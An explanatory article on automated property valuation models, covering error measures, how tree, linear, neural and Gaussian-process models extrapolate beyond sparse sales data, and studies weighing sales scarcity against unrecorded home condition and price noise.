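# Extrapolation failures of predictive models where data are sparse: evidence from automated property valuation

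## How automated valuation works and how its errors are measured

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a property's market value without an appraiser's judgment. Market value is roughly the price a home would sell for after proper marketing, if the buyer and seller were unrelated and neither was forced to make the deal. A user enters an address, and the software matches it to property records and recent sales and returns an estimate within seconds. Zillow, the largest American listing site, publishes such estimates for about 116 million US homes.

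When one of those homes sells, the sale price shows how far off the model was. Few predictive systems can be checked against so many outcomes, which makes AVMs a good case for studying how prediction fails where data are sparse. Their errors are usually small where many similar homes have sold recently. They tend to grow in thin markets, which are areas or property types with few recent sales for a model to learn from. Zillow warns in *The Zestimate Explained* that its estimate is less accurate in neighborhoods without many recent transactions and in areas where the homes are unique.

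### Who uses the estimates

Mortgage lenders use AVMs for refinances, home equity lines of credit, quality control and loans that are small relative to the home's value, according to *State of Automated Valuation Models*, a paper on the Mortgage Bankers Association's website. Lenders care about the ratio of the loan to the home's value. A $200,000 loan against a home that a model values at $250,000 has a ratio of 80%. If the home would sell for only $210,000, the ratio is 95%, and after a small fall in prices the lender would not recover the full loan through foreclosure.

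Tax assessors must value every home, not only those whose owners want a loan. The Cook County Assessor's Office, which covers Chicago and its suburbs, builds models that help set the assessed value of every residential property in the county. If a model overvalues a home by 10%, its owner pays more than a fair share of the tax and other owners pay less.

Estimates on listing sites influence asking prices and offers, and even a rough estimate can be useful. *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes*, an INFORMS summary of a study, reports that Zillow's estimates raised sellers' profits by 4.36% on average. The gain was larger in poorer neighborhoods (4.78%) than in wealthier ones (4.21%), even though the estimates were less accurate in the poorer ones, because buyers and sellers there had less information beforehand.

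Investors use AVMs to price pools of mortgages and to choose houses to buy. Across a large pool, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but an error common to the whole pool does not. When a buyer chooses houses by comparing the model's values with asking prices, the houses that look like bargains will include a disproportionate number that the model has overvalued.

In *Metrics for evaluating the performance of machine learning based automated valuation models*, Steurer, Hill and Pfeifer (2021) report that, in their experience, customers want estimates that are as unbiased as possible and make any cautious adjustment themselves. They make an exception for firms that value their own collateral and gain from a high figure. They also cite earlier arguments that banks may instead prefer low estimates out of caution, and that assessors may prefer them because they bring fewer complaints.

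### Four kinds of model

Like an appraiser, a comparable-sales model finds recent sales of similar homes nearby, adjusts each price for the differences, and combines the results. If a house down the street is 100 square feet smaller than the one being valued and sold for $235,000, and space in the area is worth $130 a square foot, that sale implies a value of $248,000. The method depends directly on recent sales. ATTOM (2026), a property-data company, said it rebuilt its own model around 30 years of sales for this reason, with the old prices adjusted to present-day values.

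Hedonic regression treats price as a function of a home's features. Its simplest form is price = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e, where each x is a recorded feature such as floor area or age, each b is the price of one more unit of that feature, and e is the part of the price the features don't explain. Analysts choose the values of b that minimize the squared errors on past sales. The equation is easy to read and check, but it adds the same amount for a garage to every house's predicted price unless the analyst includes terms that let the amount vary.

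Repeat-sales indexing does not use a home's features. An index tracks homes that have sold at least twice and measures how much local prices rose between the two dates. The model then adjusts a home's last sale price by the percentage change in the index. For example, it values a house that sold for $160,000 before a 55% rise at $248,000. This method cannot value a home with no known earlier sale, and it does not account for changes to the home since its last sale, such as a new kitchen or a decade of neglect. The European AVM Alliance, in its *Glossary of Terms & Definitions*, classes indexing as a neighboring method and reserves the name AVM for models that can value a home with no sales history.

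Boosted decision trees are a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts past sales by a series of yes-or-no questions (is the house larger than 1,800 square feet? is it within a mile of a train station?) and predicts the average value for each resulting group. Boosting starts from the average of all prices, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats this correction hundreds of times. Staff of the Cook County office described in Posit's *Open source property assessment* (2023) how they replaced a linear regression with a single county-wide model of this type, and the office's documentation lists the same type for 2025. Trees can assign a garage a higher value in one suburb than in another without an analyst specifying the difference, which a simple hedonic equation cannot do.

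Many providers blend these methods. Steurer and colleagues report that hedonic regression is the traditional benchmark, but most AVMs now use some form of machine learning because it predicts prices better.

### From recorded features to an error

County records for a hypothetical house list 1,500 square feet, an age of 50 years, a second bathroom and a garage. A hedonic model fitted to local sales starts from $60,000 for the location, adds $195,000 for floor area ($130 per square foot), $15,000 for the second bathroom and $12,000 for the garage, and subtracts $30,000 for age ($600 per year). The estimate is $252,000. A month later the house sells for $240,000.

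The signed percentage error is the model's value minus the sale price, divided by the sale price. Here it is (252,000 − 240,000) / 240,000 = +5%. The absolute error is the same figure without its sign. The valuation ratio is the model's value divided by the sale price, here 1.05, and a ratio of 1 means the two are equal. A tester needs many such sales to judge a model. The table lists this house as home A, along with four other invented homes.

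| Home | Model's value | Sale price | Signed error | Valuation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $252,000 | $240,000 | +5% | 1.05 |
| B | $294,000 | $300,000 | −2% | 0.98 |
| C | $412,000 | $400,000 | +3% | 1.03 |
| D | $460,000 | $500,000 | −8% | 0.92 |
| E | $130,000 | $100,000 | +30% | 1.30 |

The median absolute error is 5%, the middle of the five absolute errors (2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 30%). Home E raises the mean absolute error to 9.6%, almost twice the median. P10, the share of valuations within 10% of the sale price, is 80%. If the model had valued home E at $200,000, an error of 100%, neither the median nor P10 would have changed. In *AVM Testing*, a glossary from the valuation company Clear Capital, Ulch criticizes the median for hiding the cases where a model was far off, and says consumer-facing sites favor it because it makes a model look more accurate. The median of the signed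 errors, +3% here, measures bias, the tendency to value homes too high or too low overall. The cheapest home in the table has the highest ratio and the most expensive has the lowest, a pattern that assessors call regressivity.

Suppose the tester had requested values for six homes and the model had returned none for the sixth. The hit rate, the share of requested properties for which a model returns a value, would be five in six, or 83%. A provider can improve its accuracy figures by accepting a lower hit rate. If the model also withheld a value for home E, P10 would rise to 100% and the median error would fall to 4%, but the hit rate would drop to 67%. An accuracy figure without a hit rate therefore doesn't show how many hard cases the provider declined.

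Percentage errors are larger when a model overvalues a house than when it undervalues one by the same factor. Valuing a $100,000 house at $200,000 is a 100% error, but valuing a $200,000 house at $100,000 is only a 50% error. The choice of error measure affects which model ranks best. Steurer and colleagues collected 48 measures, applied them to five models of home prices in the Austrian city of Graz, and found that the ranking of the models changed with the measure.

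### Where the data run out

Extrapolation is prediction for a case whose features fall outside the ranges or combinations in the training data. Suppose the largest house sold in a county has 3,500 square feet and the model must value one with 7,000. The hedonic equation above would keep adding $130 for each extra square foot. Boosted trees would treat the house much like the largest ones in the data, because no tree has a size cutoff above 3,500 square feet. The two estimates could differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars, and no local sale could show which was closer. The same problem can occur with an unfamiliar combination of features, such as a Victorian house on ten acres in a county where old houses have sold only in town.

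An ordinary 1,500-square-foot house in a rural county with four sales last year lies well inside the range of the data, but it has few comparable sales. The estimate therefore depends on a handful of prices and would shift if one of them had been different. Modelers respond by adding sales from farther away. Zillow uses data from an area as large as a county and calls this extrapolating local trends, using "extrapolating" in a looser sense. The added sales make the estimate more stable, but they may come from places where similar houses sell for different prices.

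A model can also misjudge homes that did not sell, even if it was trained on thousands of sales of homes of every size and age. Owners often repair a house before listing it. If this leaves sold homes in better condition than unsold homes with the same recorded features, the unsold homes are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different population than the training data. A test on recent sales would not reveal the problem, because it would include only sold homes.

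More sales data would improve the estimate for the house with few neighbors. The data would help less with the mansion unless they included mansions, and would not help with the unsold homes if they came from the same selective market. The effect of more data depends on the source of the error. Reducible uncertainty is the part that more or better data would remove. Irreducible noise is the variation in price that remains among homes with the same recorded features, however many sales are used to train the model. The European AVM Alliance calls this noise random error and attributes it to differences in the circumstances of sale and in buyers' preferences and information.

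Suppose homes with identical records sell at prices with a standard deviation of 8% around their average, and a model predicts the next sale from the average of n earlier ones. Its typical error is 8% × √(1 + 1/n), which is 11.3% with one earlier sale, 8.9% with four, and 8.04% with a hundred. In this idealized market, the first few sales provide nearly all the benefit of extra data. Real homes rarely have identical records, so a real model needs many more sales. The 8% noise depends on what the records contain. If the county began to record the condition of each kitchen, some of that noise would become predictable.

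Many AVMs attach to each value a forecast standard deviation (FSD), the model's estimate of the typical percentage error of that valuation. MISMO (2026), the mortgage industry's standards body, gave final status in April to a common score for expressing this confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed frequency. With an FSD of 7%, the invented house has a range of roughly $234,000 to $270,000, and about 68% of sale prices should fall inside ranges built that way. Statisticians call the share that does fall inside coverage, but AVM vendors also use that word for something close to the hit rate. A model can be well calibrated on average even if its ranges are too narrow in the countryside and too wide in the suburbs.

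### What providers report

Zillow's national median error is 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes off it, according to August 2026 figures relayed in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* by the Illinois estate agent Firks (2026). The gap exists partly because the model can use the asking price once an owner lists a home. Redfin, a rival site, gives 1.96% for listed homes. In May 2026, ATTOM announced a median error of 2.9%, with more than 80% of valuations within 10% of the price.

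HouseCanary advertises a median error of 2.7% in *Data, Analytics & Valuations*. Another HouseCanary page gives 2.8% for urban homes, 3.4% for suburban and 5.1% for rural. The median for all homes cannot be lower than the median for every group, so the two pages must use different sets of sales. Neither HouseCanary nor ATTOM separates listed from unlisted homes in these headline figures, so they are a poor guide to whether either company's model is more accurate than Zillow's for unlisted homes.

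A single national median is also a poor measure of accuracy in thin markets, because they contribute few of the sales. In a test with 9,500 city sales and 500 rural ones, even if the model missed every rural price by 40%, the national median error would only move from the 50th percentile of the city errors to about the 53rd. Zillow's July 2025 breakdown by area shows how much local variation the national figure for off-market homes leaves out.

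| Off-market homes | Median error | Within 10% | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 4.27% | 80.03% | 92.75% |
| United States | 7.01% | 62.71% | 83.20% |
| Pittsburgh | 11.37% | 45.67% | 69.76% |
| Vermont | 12.03% | 44.04% | 67.80% |

In Vermont, almost a third of these valuations missed the sale price by more than 20%, compared with about 7% in Las Vegas. Zillow publishes about 243,000 off-market values for Alaska but no error figures. Errors vary similarly in New Zealand, where the median error of the site Homes.co.nz reached 14% in small areas in November 2025, as Hamilton-Chadwick (2025) reported for the bank Westpac.

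A shortage of sales is an obvious possible explanation in Vermont, which is small and rural, but a less obvious one in Pittsburgh, a metropolitan area where Zillow values about 880,000 off-market homes. Errors like these have four competing explanations. The simplest is that where few homes sell, a model has too little evidence to estimate local prices precisely. The second is that the evidence is poor, since any one sale price is noisy and the records seldom show a home's condition. The third is that the training objective may cause the errors, because a model that minimizes its average error on incomplete information does best by pulling its estimates for unusual homes toward the average. The fourth is that the homes that sell may differ from the homes that lenders and assessors need to value, in which case a model could fit every recorded sale closely and still misprice the rest.

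## The case that too few sales cause the errors

An AVM learns local prices from sales, and where few homes sell, its estimates depend more on the form of the model. If this shortage causes the errors, they should shrink as the model gets more sales, even if prices stay as noisy and property records as incomplete as before. Several tests show that pattern, though researchers usually created the shortage by withholding sales.

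### What each model does beyond its data

Suppose a model is trained on sales from a city where every home sold had at most 300 m² of floor area and fetched $4,000 per m². The model is then used to value a 500 m² home. That home would sell for $1.7 million, because buyers pay $4,000 per m² for the first 300 m² but only $2,500 for each additional square meter. The training sales include no homes large enough to show the lower rate.

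If the top leaf (final group) of a decision tree holds homes of 250 to 300 m², with an average price of $1.1 million, the tree values every larger home at $1.1 million, which is 35% too low for this home. Combining many trees doesn't help. A random forest averages trees grown on random resamples of the data, and *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that the forest's prediction is therefore a weighted average of training prices, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The predictions of boosted trees also stop changing with size beyond the last size cutoff.

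Sparse data also cause tree models to make errors inside the range of the training data. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains that trees place each cutoff midway between two training homes. Wide gaps between homes therefore make the predictions change in large steps. If the only sales of larger homes are at 200 and 300 m², the cutoff falls at 250 m², and one extra square meter there can move the estimate from $800,000 to $1.2 million.

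*Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) describes a partial fix from time-series forecasting, in which trees set the parameters of another model and that model makes the forecast. The forecast can then fall outside the training range. A housing version might use trees to set a price per square meter for each neighborhood and multiply it by floor area. It would value the large home at $2.0 million, which is 18% too high. An ordinary linear regression would give the same value because it continues the $4,000 trend.

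Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Such a network approximates a curve with connected straight segments, and the last segment continues beyond the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear along any direction leading out of the training range. In the example, the last segment would have a slope close to $4,000 per m², so the network would also predict about $2.0 million.

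Gaussian process models, which are common in spatial statistics, treat the prices of nearby or similar homes as correlated. They start from a prior mean m, such as the average price in the city, and a prior variance v. Rambelli and Sigrist (2025), in *An accuracy-runtime trade-off comparison of scalable Gaussian process approximations for spatial data*, give the standard prediction formula, which for one new home amounts to:

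estimate = m + k(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = v − k(K + σ²I)⁻¹kᵀ

Here y lists the sale prices, K holds the covariances among the sold homes, σ² is the variance of the price noise, I is the identity matrix, and k lists the covariances between the new home and each sold one. As the new home becomes less like all the sold homes, k approaches zero, so the estimate approaches m and the variance rises toward v.

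An example with a single sale shows how quickly a sale's influence fades as correlation falls. Suppose the prior mean is $3,000 per m², the prior standard deviation is $600, the noise standard deviation is $300, and one home sells for $4,000 per m². At the same spot, the model estimates a local price level of $3,800 with a standard deviation of $268. Where the correlation with that spot is 0.5, the estimate is $3,400 with a standard deviation of $537. At a correlation of 0.05, the estimate is $3,040 with a standard deviation of $599, nearly the same as the prior.

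The estimate for the 500 m² home depends on the prior mean. If the prior mean is the average training price, say $700,000, the estimate falls back toward that figure, which is 59% too low. If the prior mean is a linear trend in floor area, the estimate returns to $2.0 million. The variance widens either way, and some methods use this to flag cases far from the training data.

Rambelli and Sigrist also fitted Gaussian processes to 17,751 house sales in Lucas County, Ohio. They tested the models on 3,803 homes scattered among the training locations and on another 3,803 in areas with no training sales. In the areas without training sales, some crude approximations, which follow the available data less faithfully, predicted prices better than the exact calculation did.

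When too few homes have sold nearby, a comparable-sales model uses sales from farther away. *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal* (Popelier, Sarazin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the distance from a home to its 40 nearest sales averages 98 meters in Fayette County in the United States and 353 meters in Ille-et-Vilaine, a French department with a sparse countryside. The standard deviation in Ille-et-Vilaine is 628 meters, so some homes there must have comparables much farther away than the average. In the example, the nearest homes of about 500 m² might be in a cheaper town, where they sell for $1.3 million.

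| Model | Source of the estimate for 500 m² | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Average of the top leaf | $1.1m | −35% |
| Linear regression | Trend of $4,000 per m² | $2.0m | +18% |
| ReLU network | Slope of the last segment | about $2.0m | about +18% |
| Gaussian process, constant prior mean | Average training home | about $0.7m | about −59% |
| Comparable sales | Large homes in a cheaper town | $1.3m | −24% |

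All of these models could fit homes below 300 m² reasonably well, so finding out which one to trust for larger homes would require testing them on sales of larger homes. Adding one such sale to the training data might not be enough to give the trees a new leaf, since tree software often requires a minimum number of sales per leaf, but a few dozen between 300 and 500 m² would produce new leaves with sensible averages. The straight line would barely move, because thousands of smaller homes would outweigh the new sales and a single slope can't fit both size ranges. More data therefore corrects this kind of error only if the model is flexible enough to fit it.

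### What denser data add inside the range

More sales should also improve the estimates for homes of ordinary size. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) work out the effect for ReLU networks in *Exactness at Inference*. A straight segment of width h misses the true curve by up to roughly h²c/8, where c is the curve's largest second derivative (how sharply it bends), so halving the width cuts the maximum error to about a quarter.

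They then trained small networks of twelve units to reproduce y = x² from 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of usable breakpoints, where one segment meets the next, rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly improved where training placed the breakpoints.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of features. To cut the error to a quarter, a network needs twice as many pieces along every feature, which is twice as many in total for one feature and 1,024 times as many for ten. Home prices are probably simpler than this worst case, but the calculation helps explain how a county with thousands of sales can have too few sales of old houses with large lots near a particular school.

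### Errors where sales are sparse

*The Architecture of Trust* (2025) puts the median error of modern AVMs below 5% in markets with many recent sales, and says accuracy falls rapidly in thin markets and for unique homes. Comparisons between places tend to show the same pattern, but they rarely isolate the effect of the number of sales. *Residential Price Modeling using Spatially Validated Machine Learning Methods* (2026) reports much larger errors in Rawalpindi–Islamabad, Pakistan, than in Toronto. It attributes them to sparse data, but also to more varied housing and to influences on price that its features missed, such as the premium for gated communities.

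A more informative test stays within one market and removes the sales around the homes being valued. An ordinary random split leaves many neighbors of each test home in the training data. A spatial split withholds whole areas, so the model must value homes there without any local sales. In the same 2026 paper, one set of models explained 92 to 93 percent of price variation (R²) with random splits but only 11 to 68 percent with spatial splits. The records were no poorer and the market no noisier in the spatial tests, so the missing local sales are the most likely reason for most of the drop. Deppner and Cajias (2022) also found that tree-based models look more accurate with random splits than in spatially separated tests. A spatial split is harsher than most thin markets, though, because it leaves the model with no sales at all from the area.

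Property types that seldom sell are also hard to value. Seufert, Goeyvaerts and Damen (2023), in *See how the land lies*, used all Belgian sales of vacant and built-on land from 2018 and found vacant land prices much harder to predict than house prices. In the Welsh Government's *Testing land valuation methods* (2026), one model's errors often exceeded half of the land value, and it did poorly in small census areas that the testers had kept out of training. A formula based on replacement cost less depreciation also did poorly. Its typical error was above 100%, and it was less accurate than giving every property the average value. Scarce sales may not fully explain the errors in either country, since Seufert and colleagues also mention that it is hard to record everything that affects land value.

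A shortage of sales can also limit the choice of model. *Irish Property Price Estimation Using A Flexible Geo-spatial Smoothing Approach* (2021) names a lack of training data, particularly outside large urban areas, as the main obstacle to using tree-based models in Ireland. In Germany, Stang, Krämer and colleagues compared methods on 1.2 million properties. Boosted trees were the most accurate overall, but other methods were more accurate in some regions.

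The largest rural test fits the shortage explanation less well. Bogin and Shui (2018), in *Appraisal Accuracy and Automated Valuation Models in Rural Areas*, a working paper from the US Federal Housing Finance Agency, trained models on 336,216 rural home purchases and tested them on another 84,154. The best of the models they first compared, a random forest, had a root mean squared error of 0.297 in the logarithm of price, or a typical error of roughly 30%. The hedonic regression had an error of 0.319, and boosted trees had 0.321.

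The third of a million sales were spread thinly, since they came from the whole rural United States over three and a half years. Divided evenly among the country's roughly 3,100 counties, they would amount to about 30 per county per year. The random forest also fitted its training sales far better than the test sales, and more data usually narrow such a gap. The hedonic regression showed no such overfitting. More sales with the same recorded features would therefore do little to improve it, and most of its error must come from the simplicity of the equation, from missing features or from noise.

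Some rural sales take place but never reach the people who build the models. Steinley reports in *Appraisal Challenges*, a presentation on the Freddie Mac website, that shared listing services are uncommon in rural markets, many records are offline or out of date, and auctions are the most common kind of sale in some areas. Better record-keeping could make more of these sales available to modelers, but it could do less about low turnover, which is also one proposed reason for larger errors in majority-Black neighborhoods.

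### Adding sales in steps

The most direct evidence comes from training the same model on increasing numbers of sales from one place. In *Meta-Transfer Learning Powered Temporal Graph Networks for Cross-City Real Estate Appraisal*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) trained models on the first 20, 100 or 500 sales recorded in each of three Chinese cities and tested them on the later ones. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error of boosted trees, which used only local sales, and of MetaTransfer, the researchers' own method, which also learned from three larger cities.

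| City | Model | 20 sales | 100 sales | 500 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mianyang | Boosted trees | 25.1% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Mianyang | MetaTransfer | 13.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Shaoxing | Boosted trees | 24.0% | 21.0% | 17.3% |
| Shaoxing | MetaTransfer | 16.1% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| Zhuhai | Boosted trees | 57.6% | 30.6% | 14.2% |
| Zhuhai | MetaTransfer | 18.3% | 14.7% | 10.5% |

The errors of the boosted trees were still falling at 500 sales. This is plausible because the data for each city cover about 280 residential communities, so 500 sales is fewer than two per community. In the idealized market of identical homes, a handful of sales provided nearly all the benefit, but a model of a real city needs a handful for each of many kinds of homes in many places.

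But the larger training sets also included more recent sales, because Zhang and colleagues took the earliest sales first. A model trained on Zhuhai's first 20 sales, which began in January 2018, had to predict prices as late as December 2019. The test sets also differed, since each contained only the remaining sales. Some of the improvement, perhaps a good deal of it in Zhuhai, may come from more recent prices rather than from the number of sales.

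### Borrowing sales from other cities

In both Mianyang and Shaoxing, MetaTransfer did better with 20 local sales than boosted trees did with 500. This supports the shortage explanation, because data on sales in other cities cannot make prices in Mianyang less noisy or show the condition of its homes. The data can only provide general information about how prices work, which 20 local sales are too few for a model to learn.

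The method draws on up to 73,880 sales from Chengdu, 31,681 from Wuhan and 15,671 from Guangzhou. It repeatedly adapts a neural network to part of one city's sales and tests it on another part, to find starting parameters that need only a few local sales to adjust to a new city. A separate network weights each sale from the source cities, giving less weight to those that don't improve predictions for the target city. For Mianyang, sales in the cheaper, less built-up parts of the big cities got the most weight. Removing Chengdu, the nearest source city, worsened Mianyang's estimates the most. Hiding the prices of past sales in the source cities worsened them more than hiding the features of the homes, so the most useful information from those cities seems to be how one sale price relates to others nearby.

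MetaTransfer also has a different design from the local models, which accounts for some of its lead. A simpler comparison uses one plain neural network with and without pretraining on the source cities. With 20 local sales, pretraining lowered the network's error from 23.7% to 19.8% in Mianyang, from 23.8% to 21.0% in Shaoxing and from 45.1% to 33.8% in Zhuhai. With 500 sales, it still helped in Mianyang and Shaoxing but raised the error in Zhuhai from 14.6% to 16.3%, which suggests that data from elsewhere can make predictions less accurate once a city has enough sales of its own.

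The data for these cities were only partly sparse. The data set had 894 to 1,782 sales for each city, and the researchers withheld most of them from training. Each city has more than two million inhabitants, so the shortage was more in one listing platform's records than in the housing market.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Homogeneous Feature Transfer and Heterogeneous Location Fine-tuning for Cross-City Property Appraisal Framework*, ran an earlier test with asking prices from six Chinese cities. They split a neural network into two parts. One learned from features that mean the same everywhere, such as floor area and building type, and was reused unchanged in the new city. The other learned the new city's districts and housing complexes. In Hohhot, a network pretrained on Shanghai data reached an R² of 0.588 with 1,260 local records, compared with 0.523 for a network trained on 5,048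 local records alone. With 420 local records, the pretrained network reached 0.446.

Guo and colleagues created the scarcity by keeping 5, 10 or 15 records from each housing complex. A real thin market would not produce such an even sample, and many complexes would have no sales. They also attribute the low R² in the two smallest cities to a lack of data, but the percentage errors there were lower than in Beijing. A conventional network trained on local data was off by 10.8% on average in Baotou and by 15.1% in Beijing, which had 13 times as many records. R² is low wherever prices vary little, even if the estimates are close.

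### Learning from homes without prices

Property records are often plentiful where sales with prices are scarce. Du, Wang and Peng (2023), in *DoRA*, used such records from Taiwan to train a neural network. They first trained it on 434,243 homes without prices to predict which of 350 towns each home was in from the home's other features. Another training objective made the network's internal representations similar for homes in the same town and different for homes in different towns. They then trained the network on prices, using one or five randomly chosen sales from each of Taiwan's 22 cities, at most 110 sales in total.

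With five sales per city, DoRA's mean absolute percentage error was 31.9% for buildings, 30.3% for apartments and 31.7% for houses. The boosted trees that Du and colleagues trained on the same sales had errors of 34.8%, 39.5% and 36.3%. With one sale per city, the gap for buildings was wider, with errors of 38.8% for DoRA and 50.5% for the trees. But P10 hardly differed in the five-sale test, at 20.5% for both methods on apartments and about 23% for both on houses. DoRA seems to have avoided some very large errors without making many more of the valuations accurate, and an error of 30% is too large for most lending.

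Du and colleagues created scarcity artificially too, by sampling a few sales from a much larger set of priced ones. They also report results for three areas in simulations of extreme scarcity. For houses in Wugu District, DoRA's error was 2.6%, with every estimate within 10% of the price, while the error for boosted trees was 163%. Figures that extreme probably come from only a few houses. For buildings in Nantou City, the errors were closer to those in the main test, at 39.7% for DoRA and 52.7% for boosted trees.

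### Choosing better comparables

Another way to cope with few sales is to make better use of them. Most comparable-sales models pick the nearest sales or follow a fixed rule for similarity. Popelier and colleagues instead trained a model to select the sales. It converts each home's features into a list of numbers, finds the sales whose numbers best match those of the home being valued, and uses a weighted average of their prices as its estimate. Training adjusts the conversion to make the estimates more accurate.

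They tested it on five data sets from France, the United States and Brazil, each with between 15,368 and 83,067 records. When the model could use only a few comparables, learned selection clearly beat choosing the nearest sales in four of the five places. The exception was Porto Alegre in Brazil, where 30.5% of homes had almost the same price as their nearest comparable, so choosing the nearest sales already worked very well.

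An extended version, which adjusts the weighted average for differences between the homes, had a median error of 13.1% in Ille-et-Vilaine, compared with 13.2% for the leading neural network and 16.1% for boosted trees. Popelier and colleagues divide the gap between the estimate and the price by whichever is smaller, which gives undervaluations more weight than the usual percentage error does.

None of these tests singled out sparse areas, and the distance to comparables does not explain the differences in error among the five places. King County in the United States has the longest average distance, 604 meters, but the extended model's error there was 8.8%, lower than in São Paulo, where comparables are a third as far away. Also, when the method is set to choose 40 sales, it considers only the 85 geographically nearest. If none of those 85 is a large house, it cannot find a good match for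 a 500 m² home.

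## The case that unseen condition and noisy prices cause the errors

Two houses on the same street were both built in 1975, and county records list 1,500 square feet, three bedrooms and a garage for each. One has a new kitchen and the other has a leaking roof. A model that works from those records must give them the same value, no matter how many sales it was trained on. Their prices could differ even if both were in good repair, because one owner may have to sell within a month while the other can wait for a better offer. If differences in condition and in sellers' circumstances cause most of the error, some market segments will stay hard to value even where many homes sell.

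In *Automated Valuation Services*, Schulz and Wersing (2020) studied Aberdeen, Scotland, an active housing market, using a source that covers about 95% of the city's resales. They removed unusual properties and trained their models on a year of sales at a time, or roughly 2,600 homes. Even so, the most accurate models put only about 52% of values within 10% of the sale price and 82% within 20%. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 14 to 15%. The models used fairly few features, such as floor area, location, energy rating and whether the home had a garage.

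### Three parts of the error

Schulz and Wersing write the expected squared error of a valuation model as a sum of three terms:

E[(p − m̂)²] = (E[p|x] − E[m̂])² + Var(m̂) + σ²

Here p is the sale price, x is the list of recorded features, and m̂ is the model's estimate. The first term is the squared bias, which is the squared difference between the true average price of homes with features x and the average estimate the model would give if trained on many different samples of sales. The second term is the estimation variance, or how much the estimate changes from one training sample to another. The last term, σ², is the variance of the irreducible noise.

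Suppose that differences in condition scatter the prices of such homes by 12%, and that bargaining and urgency scatter them by another 9%. The variances of independent sources add, so the noise variance is 144 + 81 = 225, which is a scatter of 15%. Suppose also that the model has a bias of 5% and estimates ten numbers from local sales, such as the price of a square foot and of a garage. In a linear regression, the estimation variance is then about 225 × 10/n for n sales. The last column of the table shows the typical error if the records also included condition, which would remove 144 from the noise variance but give the model an eleventh number to estimate.

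| Sales | Noise | Squared bias | Estimation variance | Typical error | Typical error with condition recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 225 | 25 | 90 | 18.4% | 11.9% |
| 100 | 225 | 25 | 22.5 | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 225 | 25 | 2.25 | 15.9% | 10.3% |

Recording condition would lower the error by 6.5 percentage points with no extra sales, while forty times as many sales would lower it by only 2.5 points. In a real market, extra sales would keep reducing the error for longer, but noisy prices would still limit how far it could fall.

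Yan and Rahal argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) that researchers should call an error irreducible only relative to the information they have. They divide reducible error into errors from the form of the model, poorly measured features and a poorly measured outcome. In valuation, condition is a missing feature, and the sale price is an imperfect measure of market value. A model that predicted the market value of every home in the example exactly would still miss the sale prices by 9%. For a lender or assessor who wants the market value, that part of the measured error is not a fault in the model.

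### How widely prices scatter

Economists have measured this scatter because it affects borrowers and owners. Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Collateral value uncertainty and mortgage credit provision*, show that houses with less predictable values receive less mortgage credit. Their working paper uses US sales from 2000 to 2020. They first fitted a hedonic model that let the effects of house features vary by county and over time, then fitted a second model to the squared errors of the first to learn which kinds of houses are hard to price.

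A sale price typically differed from the hedonic prediction by about 26%. This scatter was larger for older houses and for houses unusually large or small for their area, and smaller for houses renovated in the previous five years. The renovation result fits the explanation that unseen condition causes errors, since a 1920s house may be derelict or restored, but a recently renovated one is less likely to be derelict. Zip codes with high scatter in 2010 still had high scatter in 2020, so the cause is more likely to be the local housing stock than temporary market conditions.

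Where the scatter was one standard deviation higher, lenders were about 25% more likely to reject a mortgage because of the collateral, an increase of half a percentage point. The share of the price they lent was also 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points lower, but interest rates were only 0.01 to 0.02 points higher. Buyers in these areas had lower incomes and credit scores, which could have explained the results. Jiang and Zhang therefore repeated the analysis using only the scatter they could predict from how much a house differed from others in its county. This predicted scatter had no clear link to buyers' incomes or credit scores, and the effects on lending remained.

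The 26% includes everything the hedonic model missed, both noise that nobody could predict and qualities that any visitor would notice. Comparing two sales of the same house removes much of the effect of those qualities, because a good view or a poor layout affects both prices. Giacoletti, in *Idiosyncratic Risk in Housing Markets*, did this with about 284,000 resales from 2001 to 2012 in the Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco areas. He adjusted the purchase price and any later spending on permitted remodeling for growth in the local price index, then compared the total with the resale price. He then removed differences linked to zip code, house size, purchase price and type of sale.

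The remaining scatter was between about 11% and 18%, depending on the city and year, and did not grow with the time between the two sales. If it came from gradual changes, such as slow decay in some houses and unrecorded improvements in others, it should have been larger after ten years than after two. Giacoletti concludes that most of the scatter probably arises at the time of sale. It was also almost uncorrelated between neighboring houses, so data from extra sales on the same street would have been little help in predicting it.

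A gain between two sales contains the noise of both prices. If the two are equally noisy and independent, the scatter of one price is the scatter of the gain divided by √2, or roughly 8 to 13%. This is well below 26%, which suggests that lasting qualities missing from the records matter more than luck at the time of sale. But the two figures come from different places. Land made up 70 to 80% of house values in Giacoletti's three areas, far more than in the country as a whole, so differences between buildings probably mattered less there.

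The circumstances of a sale can also shift its price in a predictable direction. In the same California data, short sales, in which a lender accepts less than the owner owes, had prices roughly 8 to 20% lower than comparable ordinary sales. If a model's data don't identify short sales, it will treat those low prices as ordinary evidence of local values.

Sagi, in *Asset-level risk and return in real estate investments*, found a similar pattern in 3,976 commercial properties that institutions bought and later sold between 1978 and 2013. The variance of a property's gain included a one-time component, present however short the holding period, that was nearly three times as large as the variance from a year of random drift. In standard deviations, this component was about 17% for the purchase and sale together, against 10% for a year of drift. If values only drifted at random, the variance would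 be near zero for very short holding periods and would grow steadily with time.

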